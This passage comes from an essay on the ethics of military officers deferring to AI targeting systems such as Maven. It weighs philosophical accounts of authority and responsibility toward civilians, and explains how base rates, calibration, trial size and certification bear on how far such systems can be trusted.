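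This is different from lacking a common unit of measurement. Nobody has a unit of justice, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas. An officer can likewise know that a strike is plainly excessive without a fixed rate for weighing neighbours' lives against rockets.

Kozlovski also describes a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. The commanding officer could negotiate or punish the soldiers harshly, and must weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to build software that gives each consideration a precise weight and calculates the best response, because several responses are defensible and no amount of data or computing power would show that one of them is best.

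Some strikes are probably like this. The officer could attack now, with two to four neighbours at risk, or wait until they leave and accept some chance that the rockets are fired first. If the reasons leave both options open, the track-record argument for deference doesn't apply, because there is no single correct answer that the system could find more often than she does. Enoch's argument doesn't apply either, because letting someone else choose between two permissible options doesn't reduce her risk of acting wrongly.

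Kozlovski discusses two ways to decide in such cases. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a person can give herself a reason to choose an option by committing to it. Others think the problem lies in vague standards, and that people can solve it by adopting one of several legitimate interpretations. A commander could do this for a whole force by ordering officers to interpret "excessive" in a particular way, within the limits of the law. The order would give them a new reason because the commander has practical authority, which a targeting system lacks. If the system favours one option anyway, it may be applying a preference that somebody built in, perhaps unintentionally.

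Listing the software's reasons would not be enough to justify its choice. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. Creaminess is a reason to eat the banana, but not to prefer it to the pear. Similarly, "high military value" is a reason to strike, but it doesn't explain why the strike is worth the neighbours' lives. An officer who has to justify the choice would need to know what trade-offs the designers built in.

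One proposal is that software should make no recommendation when reasons don't settle the choice. Kozlovski worries that this would make the software much less useful if such cases are common, though he leaves the question of how common they are to future research. A targeting system would lose less of its usefulness, because it could still identify the building and forecast the casualties, the tasks where it has the clearest advantage over the officer.

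### Which answers the officer may take from someone else

Most of these philosophers were not writing about approving officers, so the table applies their arguments to a strike in which the officer has good reason to think the source is more reliable than she is.

| Position | What the object is | Whether it is a lawful target | Whether the civilian harm is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hills and McGrath | May defer | May defer on the facts and the settled law | Should ideally understand the reasons herself |
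| Sliwa | May defer | May defer, unless the point is controversial | May defer, unless the point is controversial or she wants to avoid responsibility |
| Enoch | May defer | May defer, and sometimes must | May defer, and sometimes must |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | May defer | May defer on the facts | Should judge for herself, unless deferring would prevent much worse mistakes |
| Susienka | May defer | May take advice, but a person must own the answer | May take advice, but a person must own the answer |
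| Kozlovski | May defer | May defer where the reasons settle the answer | Needs a person's commitment or a commander's rule where they don't |

All six positions allow the officer to rely on a system with a good record of identifying buildings. Even Enoch's position gives her little reason to follow the system on civilian harm, because its record covers only identifications. A human adviser is a harder case. If a colleague with better judgment than hers tells her over the radio that the danger to the neighbours is too great, Enoch's argument favours holding fire even if the colleague gives no reason. Hills would want her to ask the colleague why, and eight minutes is probably long enough for that.

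## What is owed to the people killed on another's judgment

Raz's service conception justifies an authority by the help it gives to the person who follows it. This is enough when a patient follows a doctor, since the patient chose the doctor and bears most of the risk. The officer who follows the system also gains, because she makes fewer mistakes. But if the building turns out to be a builders' yard, the people who die are the builder and whoever is at his gate. They never accepted the system or the officer, so her better record does not obviously justify their deaths to them.

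The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised the same difficulty about states. He asked how people could, by establishing political relations among themselves, gain a right to kill others they would otherwise have no right to kill. McMahan called this challenge "moral alchemy", and *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (Renzo 2018) takes it up.

In *Fighting Unjust Wars* (2025), Renzo explains why war is harder to justify than punishment. Suppose a fair court convicts an innocent man. Someone could argue that he must accept his sentence, just as the guard must hold him, because both are subject to the court's authority. But if state A attacks state B by an honest mistake, the people of B have no duty to accept the attack, because A has no authority over them. The builder of the targeting system has no authority over them either.

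### The jailer and the jury

Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, argues that an order can bind a soldier even though carrying it out wrongs the people he kills. He begins with Jason, a jailer holding a man who was sentenced after a fair trial to twenty years for embezzling $1,000. Jason can see that anything over five years is indefensible, and he could easily let the man escape after five. Estlund thinks Jason must keep him locked up. Assuming that death is sometimes a just punishment, Estlund then extends the argument to an executioner who knows that an honest jury has convicted an innocent man.

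The order binds Jason because the trial behind it was a competent attempt to punish only the guilty, a requirement Estlund calls the honest mistake standard. If citizens sent people to prison by voting against whomever they disliked, the vote could be perfectly fair, but Jason could no longer say that someone else had taken care to determine guilt. Estlund thinks the counterpart of the trial in war is a democratic process with open and adversarial debate. If that process mistakenly sends an army into an unjust war, the war's victims are still wronged, but the soldiers who obey do nothing wrong.

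Estlund also limits how large the mistake can be. An order is no longer binding if it is not even close to what would be just on the facts as the authority states them, or if the authority's view of the facts is not even close to reasonable. In one of his examples, which resembles a mistaken nomination, a soldier receives an order to attack a particular person whom the authority wrongly, but not too unreasonably, takes for a combatant. Estlund thinks that, depending on the details, the soldier might have to carry out the order once he has raised his doubts.

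This may apply to the pilot who drops the bomb, but it doesn't fit the approving officer well. Her approval is one of the steps that should keep innocent people off the list, so her position is closer to the jury's than to Jason's. Jason can leave the question of guilt to the jurors because they have examined it, but a juror who convicts because the police computer named the defendant can't leave that question to anyone. If the officer approves without any reason to trust the system, while its makers count on officers to catch its mistakes, then nobody is checking who is in the building.

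### Orders that bind until the evidence is strong enough

Renzo wants to give weight both to the order and to its victims. He thinks a legitimate state acting in good faith gives its soldiers a duty to fight, but that other duties can outweigh it. Raz thought an order excludes the reasons the authority was supposed to consider, but Renzo thinks it only creates a presumption in favour of excluding them. The presumption lapses when the subordinate is justified in believing the order is a mistake and is sufficiently confident of this.

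In Renzo's example, a doctor tells a nurse to give a patient a pill. The nurse has a duty to give it, even if it later turns out to be lethal, because a hospital would be dangerous if nurses treated every instruction as mere advice. But a nurse with very strong evidence that the pill will kill the patient must refuse. He adds that subordinates should examine an order more closely the more likely a mistake is and the graver the injustice would be, so an order to go to war deserves far more scrutiny than an unnecessary traffic light, which deserves hardly any.

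He answers the alchemy objection by arguing that outsiders benefit too. States protect people from the violence they would face without a common authority, and a state can do this only if its decisions bind its citizens. He argues that Swedes have an interest in a legitimate Danish state deciding in good faith when Danes may attack Sweden. If states lost the right to wage war, violent conflicts would still occur, but groups with fewer scruples would lead them.

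In 2025 the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* published three comments on this account together with Renzo's reply. Christiano (2025), in *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, questions the comparison with a world in which states can't wage war at all. Ordinary police powers might be enough to suppress violent groups, and the comparison could instead be with a world in which states can bind their citizens to fight, but only in just wars. If that is the right comparison, an order that rests on an honest mistake has no authority.

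Renzo replies that soldiers would then have to work out whether a war was just before they knew whether the order bound them, which would defeat the purpose of having an authority. He compares the order to a promise to turn on a neighbour's garden sprinklers. If the switch would electrocute someone, the person who made the promise must break it. But the promise was still binding when he made it in good faith, and promises would be nearly useless if nobody could rely on one until they had checked that keeping it would harm no one.

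Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, objects that Renzo's exception depends on how sure the soldier is but not on how bad the outcome would be. Suppose obeying would contribute to the collapse of civilisation, and the soldier suspects this but isn't confident enough for the exception to apply. Renzo answers that the war might equally be necessary to prevent the collapse. If soldiers disobeyed whenever they had some reason for doubt, a state could not count on them to fight such a war.

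There is some case for obeying when in doubt about a whole war. But for identifying targets, the law sets the opposite default, which is to presume that people and shops are civilian when in doubt. An officer therefore can't approve a target merely because she isn't confident that the system has made a mistake. She may use the system's record to resolve her doubt, but if doubt remains, the presumption protects the people in the building.

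Estlund also suggests why a soldier's confidence might matter. Perhaps a consideration can justify disobedience only if the procedure probably missed it and it would have left the people in charge with no justification or excuse for giving the order. Grundmann and Lange reached a similar rule from theories of belief, but evidence such as the queue at the gate must meet a stricter test under Estlund's.

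### Who wrongs the dead

In *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, Kutz (2025) imagines Jose, a volunteer who fights in a war he later recognises as unjust. He meets Hana, a villager whose husband died because of what Jose did. Jose can tell her that his state was generally legitimate and that he didn't know the war was founded on lies. But Kutz thinks he can't add that he was justified and that she should take her complaint to his president. In Kutz's view, Jose had both a duty to obey and a duty to resist, and neither cancelled the other.

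Christiano also sees a dilemma, at least in democracies. Citizens who lose a vote owe it to their fellow citizens to go along with the result, because refusing would fail to treat them as equals. But the people under attack had no vote, and what citizens owe each other can't cancel what they owe to outsiders.

Renzo rejects the dilemma, at least for soldiers who are confident that the war is unjust. If such a soldier fights anyway, his victims clearly have a legitimate complaint, but his fellow citizens could hardly complain if he refused to kill people he had good reason to think innocent. If a soldier isn't confident enough and obeys, Renzo thinks he acts permissibly but still wrongs the people he kills, so he should regret it and may owe them an apology or compensation. Estlund finds it needlessly paradoxical to call an act both wrong and permissible, and argues instead that the state,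 rather than the soldier, wrongs the victim.

The dispute is about how to divide responsibility for a wrong between a soldier and the state that gave him the order. An officer who follows a target nomination she was free to reject cannot cite such an order.

Some survivors, like the man who lost an arm in the strike in Barisha, never get an answer. If he was a farm labourer, as he said, he was owed at least a proper investigation, an explanation of why someone took him for a fighter, and compensation. An army can't give that explanation unless it keeps a record of what the system reported and why the person in charge believed it.

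Kutz thinks Renzo's model works better for orders within a war, where the rules are clearer and soldiers can learn from their errors. Suppose Jose receives an order to shell a building that used to be a hospital and now reportedly contains weapons as well. Legal officers have approved the attack, and he sees nothing that contradicts the intelligence. Kutz would exonerate him even if the building turns out to be only a hospital, though Jose would still feel regret. Unlike Jose, the officer at the edge of the town is one of the people who have to approve the attack, and she has seen something that may contradict the intelligence.

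### Whether a command can outweigh a life

Estlund also argues that authority matters morally even when the victims are innocent. In his invented war, Crushia forces at least a million soldiers to invade Nukraine, where they kill or severely injure about 450,000 people. The average soldier harms fewer than one person in the whole war and is an immediate threat for only a tiny part of it. If only a threat to life and limb, or responsibility for one, could justify killing, Nukraine would more or less have to surrender, which many people would find hard to accept. Yet it is less clear that a vigilante may kill the same soldiers to save the country's independence. If he may not, a proper command seems to affect whether the killing is permissible.

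Renzo replies that a command could be necessary without being a reason to kill. In many countries a person must be 18 to drink, but being 18 is not a reason to have a drink. The case for killing has to come from what the war protects, such as people's interest in governing themselves. He doesn't think obedience should count at all, because disobeying an order does not in itself harm anyone.

The same is true of deference. Nobody is worse off merely because an officer used her own judgment. If she should follow the system, it is because fewer people will die by mistake or fewer rockets will hit the town she protects.

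Parry (2017), in *Authority and harm*, argues that people can have a duty to obey a command to inflict serious harm, in at least some cases where the harm would be forbidden without the command. But he denies that this justification in itself makes it harder to justify defensive force against them. If a pilot flies towards the yard on a mistaken but binding order, the order does not weaken the builder's claim to defend himself. Parry thinks resisting authorised agents often seems wrong because commands can also forbid people to cause harm. A foreign army's command would presumably not bind the builder in this way.

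### The laws of war as a guide to better judgment

The legal scholar Adil Haque uses Raz's service conception to defend the authority of the laws of war. These laws forbid attacks on civilians and generally allow attacks on combatants, whichever side is in the right. Many philosophers think this distinction is morally mistaken, because some combatants have done nothing to lose their right to life and some civilians share responsibility for an unjust attack. Haque argues that soldiers should follow the law anyway, because they will do fewer wrongs that way than if they decide case by case. In his view, soldiers are bad at judging individuals because they are afraid, may hate the enemy, and underestimate how often they are mistaken.

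In *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, Parry and Viehoff reply that Haque's standard is too low. In their view, even if soldiers do better by following the law than by using their own unaided judgment, the law does not bind them if they could, despite their faults, adopt another method that works better still. They also argue that authority of this kind, which makes up for a person's shortcomings, affects how that person should deliberate but doesn't shield them from blame. A person who violates someone's rights by obeying can still owe compensation, and the victim can still be entitled to use force against them.

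A short-sighted driver illustrates both points. He may have fewer accidents if he follows his car's lane-keeping system than if he relies on his eyes. But he could wear glasses as well, and a pedestrian he hits has the same claim on him whether or not the system was steering.

### What software cannot take over from the state

Several of these arguments depend on features that software lacks. Estlund's soldier is bound because the order came from a legitimate process. Renzo relies on the duty to support institutions that let people live together in peace, and Christiano on what citizens owe each other as equals. Parry's argument concerns commands, which a targeting system does not give. A nation has not debated whether a building is a rocket store just because its software classifies it as one.

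Renzo discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Victor Tadros that a machine could solve coordination problems by picking solutions at random, if everyone had agreed to abide by them. Tadros concludes that such problems don't require an authority, since machines are not authorities and give no orders. Renzo replies that the agreement has already solved the problem, because the hard part was getting people to agree. In any case, whether a building is a rocket store or a builders' yard is not a matter of coordination, like which side of the road to drive on, because the answer doesn't depend on what everyone agrees to do.

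If the army orders its officers to accept the system's identifications, political authority becomes relevant again, but the authority is the army's. Estlund's standard would then require the people who adopted the system to have made an honest and competent effort to keep civilians off its lists. An army that was careless about this would not meet the standard, even if the software it bought happened to be accurate.

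Haque's argument is different because it depends only on making fewer mistakes. It could therefore apply to software, but so would the objections to it. Following the system may be better than relying on her own eyes, but an officer who can send another drone to check the buildings she is unsure about has a better option than either. At the edge of the town she has no time for another drone pass, though whoever planned the night's flights may have been able to include one.

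### Whether civilians would prefer fewer mistakes

Another defence of deference addresses the people at risk. If an army is going to attack targets in a town, the residents have an interest in it making as few mistakes as possible. It seems they would choose officers who follow a more accurate system over officers who rely on their own judgment, which would give the officer a justification to offer them after all. Renzo's argument about the Danes and the Swedes has the same form, since it defends one country's authority by pointing to its benefits for another.

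In a related argument, Skerker and colleagues say that civilians can be thought of as accepting a rule that permits unavoidable and proportionate harm to civilians everywhere, themselves included. This is because civilians want their own army to protect them, and it can rarely do so without endangering civilians on the other side. The rule might cover harm to the neighbours if the building really is a rocket store, but it doesn't obviously cover harm to the builder, because the officer aims at his yard.

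The argument from preference also assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. If a system halves the share of strikes that are mistakes but leads to ten times as many strikes, there will be five times as many mistakes. CSIS estimated a tenfold increase for Maven. Faster strikes might shorten a war and save lives, but the residents would need to know that mistakes could increase before they chose the system for its accuracy. Some would also ask why they could not choose to have no strike.

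Even if a targeting system reduces the total number of mistakes, those that remain may harm different people. In an invented district of 10,000 civilian buildings, 500 are builders' yards, with lorries at night and long crates under tarpaulins. Officers who rely on their own judgment wrongly strike 100 buildings, spread evenly, so about 5 are yards. With the system, the total drops to 50, but 40 of these are yards, because the system misclassifies yards as rocket stores.

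| Civilian buildings | Struck by mistake without the system | Struck by mistake with the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 builders' yards | 5 (1%) | 40 (8%) |
| 9,500 others | 95 (1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| All 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 50 (0.5%) |

A resident who knew nothing about her own building would choose the system because it halves her risk, but the builder would not, because his risk is eight times as high. Someone could reply that a fair rule is one people would choose before they knew whether they owned a yard. This has some force, since almost any public policy leaves somebody worse off. But the builder did not make that choice, and the system exposes him to a much greater risk of death because of how he stores his pipes. Enoch's duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly favours the system, but it doesn't settle whether this distribution of risk is fair to the builder.

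The army may also be able to avoid the trade-off. Suppose it used the system but sent a second drone over anything that might be a yard, and this caught 35 of the 40 mistakes. It would mistakenly strike five yards, the same number as without the system, and ten other buildings instead of 95. Nobody's risk would rise, and most people's would fall greatly. If this is feasible, the argument from preference supports the system with the extra check. An officer could not then justify her strike to the builder's family by pointing out that the system alone made fewer mistakes than she did.

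### Whether a person must decide

The dignity objection holds that a person may be killed only on another person's judgment, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a version of it against autonomous weapons. According to Skerker and colleagues, he draws on Thomas Nagel's view that violence in war must express a relation between persons. An attacker has to acknowledge what it is about the target that makes him open to attack. Sparrow thinks that if a robot picks the target, in some sense nobody has decided whether that person should live or die, and the attacker treats him like vermin.

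Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine can break the relation between the person who launches it and the person it kills unless the machine is a full moral agent, in which case it can acknowledge the person itself. They also point out that using a weapon that spares more civilians could, in that way, show more respect for people than using an ordinary one.

Their own objection rests on what they call the martial contract. Soldiers may kill each other, on this view, because each can be thought of as having given up to enemy soldiers the right not to be attacked. The model is meant to explain why volunteers who serve reasonably just states and follow the rules of war don't wrong each other by fighting. But people can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties in return, which requires understanding the value of a human life. A machine has no projects of its own and no sense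 that it will die, so the authors think it lacks that understanding. A soldier who leaves the targeting to a machine breaks the contract, much as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's papers breaks the client's trust by sending them to another firm.

Skerker and colleagues don't object to guns or long-range missiles, because the soldier using them still chooses the target. By this test, a targeting system is acceptable if the officer still decides whom to attack. An accountant may use software to add up the figures, but if she signs whatever it produces without knowing what it has done, it is harder to say that she prepared the accounts. Similarly, an officer who has reasons to trust an identification, and then decides whether to attack the people identified, has not handed over the targeting. An officer who clicks through thirty nominations because the system has performed well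 that week comes close to handing it over, even though the law requires her click.

The contract does not help the builder, however. He never gave up his right not to be attacked, so a strike on his yard would wrong him even if the officer had identified it by herself. If civilians can object to machine judgment in particular, their objection has to rest on something broader, such as Sparrow's idea that someone must consider them as people.

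Requiring the officer to see the people she attacks would be too much. A gunner who returns fire at a position located by radar has never seen the people there, and few would say that this alone shows them disrespect. The officer can defer to the system on the identification and still consider for herself who may be in the building and next door, what would make it permissible to attack them, and how likely the system is to be wrong. If she does, a person has judged whether they may be killed, although she relied on an instrument for one of the facts.

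She also needs to know whether that fact concerns something he did. As Skerker and colleagues read Nagel, an attack respects its target if it responds to something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not to his ethnic group or his presence in a certain area. A nomination based on drone footage of rockets being unloaded concerns what someone did, while one based on a man's age, district and phone contacts may concern only whom he resembles. Both could come with a score of 95%, and an officer who sees only the score can't tell which kind of reason she would be killing him for.

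## Evidence of reliability

An officer who sees a score of 95% beside a nomination needs a reason to think that nominations with that score are right about 95% of the time. The examples so far have given her such figures, as when the system was right nine times in ten in trials on buildings and officers were right eight times in ten. A real force has to establish these figures itself, and two figures that look alike can mean very different things.

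### Better than this officer, tonight

Because Raz's normal justification thesis is comparative, the officer needs to know whether the system judges buildings like this one better than she would with the eight minutes and the pictures she has. If the officers in the trial studied each building for an hour, their results overstate her accuracy tonight, but they may understate it if those officers saw only still photographs and she has video of the gate.

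The most useful trial tests the system and human officers on the same cases. For example, testers could take 200 buildings that the system has nominated as rocket stores, find out what each one was, and show the same material to officers with an eight-minute limit.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System right | 150 | 30 |
| System wrong | 10 | 10 |

The system was right about 180 of the 200 buildings (90%) and the officers about 160 (80%). But the officer at the edge of the town already knows that she disagrees with the nomination. Officers disagreed with the system about 40 buildings, and the system was right about 30 of them, so in her situation the system has a 75% chance of being right. The earlier calculation gave 69% because it assumed that the system's mistakes and the officers' mistakes were unrelated. In this trial the officers also misread half of the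 buildings that the system misread, so their doubts are slightly weaker evidence of a system error than that calculation implied.

The comparison also depends on whether the system is used to find targets or to assess them. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CSIS, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage. Even a mediocre detector may help there, because the alternative is no search at all. Once the software has flagged a building, the alternative to deferring to it is an officer examining that building, which is harder to beat. So a force can have good reason to let a system search for targets and much less reason to let officers defer to it about what it finds.

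Stories about single cases don't show whether people or machines are more reliable. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a book about Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Given the same video, Maven detected the man in under a second. This is good evidence that the software can be quicker, but it doesn't show how often the software misses people. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that a member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but in some published tests the machine was worse.

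### How a 98.9% accurate system can be wrong about most of its nominations

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 adults, 1,000 are fighters. A targeting system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else, or 900 fighters and 990 civilians. It classifies 98,910 people correctly, so it is about 98.9% accurate, but only 900 of the 1,890 people it flags (48%) are fighters.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because nearly everyone is a civilian, and classifying civilians correctly is mostly easy. A program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate. The approving officer sees only the people the system flags, so she needs to know what share of its nominations are correct. As with the rocket stores, that share depends on how common real targets are, even at the same error rates:

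| Fighters among 100,000 adults | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |

In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson recounts an argument that some American planners make about a war at sea. They argue that once civilian ships have had time to leave an area, nearly everything still in it is hostile, so weaker algorithms would be good enough. The reasoning is sound if the civilian ships have left.

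A trial in which half the cases are fighters would make this system look excellent, because nearly all its nominations would be correct. Testers should therefore report what share of fighters and what share of civilians it flags, so that a force can calculate how many nominations would be correct in the district where it is fighting. That calculation also requires an estimate of how many fighters live there, and any error in the estimate affects the result.

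### Calibration and the choice of reference class

A system is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 nominations scored at 90% are correct. An officer who refuses to approve anything below 90% is relying on the system's calibration. If the scores are too high, she will unknowingly approve strikes that fail her own standard.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force test of an experimental program that recognised missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well when developers first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. The program was correct about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training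 data.

Good calibration is not enough either. A program that gave each of the 100,000 adults a 1% chance of being a fighter would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding one. A program can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in the cases that matter. Suppose it scores 1,000 nominations at 95%, with 800 in open country, of which 790 are correct, and 200 at the edges of towns, of which 160 are correct. The total is 950 correct, which matches the scores. But the officer's building is at the edge of a town, where only 80% of the nominations scored at 95% were correct.

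This raises the reference class problem, which is the question of which group to compare her building with. Her building is a two-storey building, a building at the edge of a town, and a building with long crates under a tarpaulin, and the system may have a different record in each of these classes and across buildings as a whole. The buildings in a narrower class are more like hers, but there are fewer past cases of them. If the trial included only ten buildings that had crates and stood at the edge of a town, and the system was right about eight, its true success rate on such buildings could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

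There is no formula for choosing the right class, but a sensible tester separates cases by features likely to change the error rate, such as cloud, season or the presence of builders' yards, and ignores features that probably don't, such as the day of the week. The tester should also choose the classes before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses afterwards can usually find some class in which the system did well.

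### How many trials are enough

A system that makes no mistakes in 300 trials may still make mistakes later. If its true error rate were 1%, it would complete 300 independent trials without an error about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A clean run of 300 therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. A single mistake would raise that limit to about 1.6%. After a clean run, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so it takes about 3,000 clean trials to show an error rate below one in a thousand.

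At the scale of the campaign against Iran, these differences matter. A 1% error rate over 13,000 targets would mean 130 wrong ones.

Small trials are also bad at showing which of two sources is better. If a system is right about 18 of 20 buildings, or 90%, its true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, so the trial doesn't show that it is more accurate than an officer who is right 80% of the time. If it is right about 180 of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%.

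The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one truck amount to little more than one trial, because whatever makes the software misclassify the truck in one frame will probably make it do so again in the next.

### Finding out what the target really was

On a test range, testers know what is in each building because they put it there. In war, the strike destroys much of the evidence, and the site is often in enemy hands. A large second explosion suggests that a building held rockets, but a man's body usually doesn't show whether he was a fighter.

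An army that counts the dead as correct hits unless someone proves otherwise will record very few mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and investigators confirm only ten of these errors, the army will record 99% accuracy when the true figure is 90%. The vehicle that Maven detected at Barisha would count as a correct hit in such a record, since the US military rejected the survivor's claim.

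Rejected nominations cause a different problem, because armies rarely check whether the rejections were right. Suppose officers approve 800 of 1,000 nominations, and 760 of the 800 prove correct. The strikes were 95% correct, but that figure measures the system and the officers' filtering together. The system alone was right 76% of the time if all 200 rejected nominations were wrong, and 96% if they were all correct. If an officer takes the 95% as the system's own record and stops filtering, the strikes may become less accurate. Errors among people the system never flagged are even harder to find. In the district of 100,000, nobody would follow up the 98,110 people it didn't flag, so nobody would discover the 100 fighters among them.

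An army can have analysts check a sample of a targeting system's nominations by hand, as Israel's reportedly did with Lavender, but analysts who study the same data may repeat its mistakes. Better evidence comes from a source the system didn't use, such as captured records or a visit to the site after the fighting has moved on. The sample should include rejected nominations and places the system passed over.

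Outside monitors' death counts are useful, but they don't isolate the software's effect. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths there in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and strikes there had been held to a stricter standard until then. The army also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi notes that the number in Iraq and Syria remains classified. These figures therefore can't show that the software made targeting worse, though they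 do count against any confident claim that it made strikes safer for civilians.

### Opponents who adapt and software that changes

Testing a targeting system is like testing a drug, except that an opponent can learn about the system and deliberately evade it. Suppose the system in the district of 100,000 relies on patterns of phone use, and half the fighters it used to identify learn to leave their phones at home. It now nominates 450 fighters and the same 990 civilians, so the share of correct nominations drops from 48% to 31% even though the software hasn't changed. An opponent can also plant decoys that look like launchers, or put rockets in vehicles that the software classifies as bread vans. The rule about 300 clean trials assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, but an opponent has a strong incentive to make it different.

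Software updates create a similar gap. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms handled snow and Russian tanks badly. Manson told Bateman that the American team gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight on the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv. The new version was probably better, but nobody could have tested it in several hundred independent cases by morning. Testers can quickly rerun old cases on a new version, but if the engineers used those cases to improve it, a good result may show only that it has memorised them.

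General-purpose language models, which the US military now uses alongside Maven's image recognition, change even more often. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that these models make it obsolete to test a system once and then use it indefinitely. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release and lets a board waive testing requirements not set by statute. Thirty days may be enough to repeat a standard test, but it is hardly enough to find out which of hundreds of wartime target nominations were right.

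Even if the software and the opponent stay the same, the data can go out of date. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school an American missile hit in Minab was once inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. A test that measured only how well software recognises objects in recent images would not catch a target list that still showed the old perimeter. Testers need to examine the whole process, from the age of the records to the label on the officer's screen.

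### What published tests have found

A week after Maven's first algorithm entered combat trials in the Middle East in December 2017, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In Somalia, operators disconnected the software because they found it useless. After a contractor helped them use it, it sometimes spotted people they had missed, but more than half its detections were still wrong, as Kraus reports from Manson's book. These results may be compatible, because the early algorithms picked up everything, as Manson explains in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Software like that will find most of the vehicles in a video but also mark many things that aren't vehicles.

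In the most direct comparison with people, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg and cited by Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that had done most to develop Maven for targeting. On these figures, the track-record argument favours deferring to the analysts, since replacing their identifications with Maven's would have raised the number of mistakes from 16 in every 100 to about 40.

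"60% correct" could mean that the software found six in ten of the tanks present, or that six in ten of the objects it called tanks were tanks. An approving officer could judge how far to trust a nomination only from the second figure. Manson's book contains a figure closer to what she needs. According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. In a town of 20 square kilometres, that would be 200 false detections. If the town held 50 real targets and Maven found them all, only one detection in five would be correct. The same review reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people moved against green jungle instead of dusty ground.

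Newer results mostly concern planning and staffing rather than the recognition of targets. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). A 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the well-known finding that a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003.

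AI has improved a great deal since 2024, and Maven has had many updates, so its accuracy is probably well above 60% by now. It may be better than the analysts at some tasks. But an officer can't infer from this how often it mistakes a builders' yard for a rocket store. Manson told Bateman that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't, and of decisions not to rely on one.

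### Relying on certifiers

No approving officer can run a targeting system's reliability trials herself, and she doesn't have to. Passengers reasonably board aircraft without reading the test reports because they have reason to believe that competent people tested the aircraft and would have grounded an unsafe one. The officer can rely on certifiers in the same way if someone holds the evidence and she has reason to believe so.

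How strongly a certificate supports a system's reliability depends on how often bad systems receive one. Suppose that half the systems submitted are good enough and that 95% of the good ones pass. If 80% of the bad ones also pass, a pass raises the chance that a system is good from 50% to only 54%. If 10% of the bad ones pass, it raises the chance to 90%. So an officer, or at least her commander, should want to know whether the certifiers have ever turned a system down.

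In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, began a pilot scheme to accredit AI models. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the methods and robustness of a program's development and testing. This is useful because careful testing makes an overstated result less likely. But a company could test its model carefully and find that it is right only 60% of the time, so the officer needs the result as well as the accreditation. The agency has since invited companies to have computer-vision models validated in a 90-day process, and those that succeed may gain a commercial advantage, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Companies therefore have a strong interest in passing, which is a reason for certifiers to collect some of the test cases themselves.

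It also has to be clear who certifies a system. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, which includes ensuring that AI is reliable and lawful, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum neither named an office to do this work nor directed funding for it. An officer told that a system is "assured" under such an arrangement may have nobody to ask what that means.

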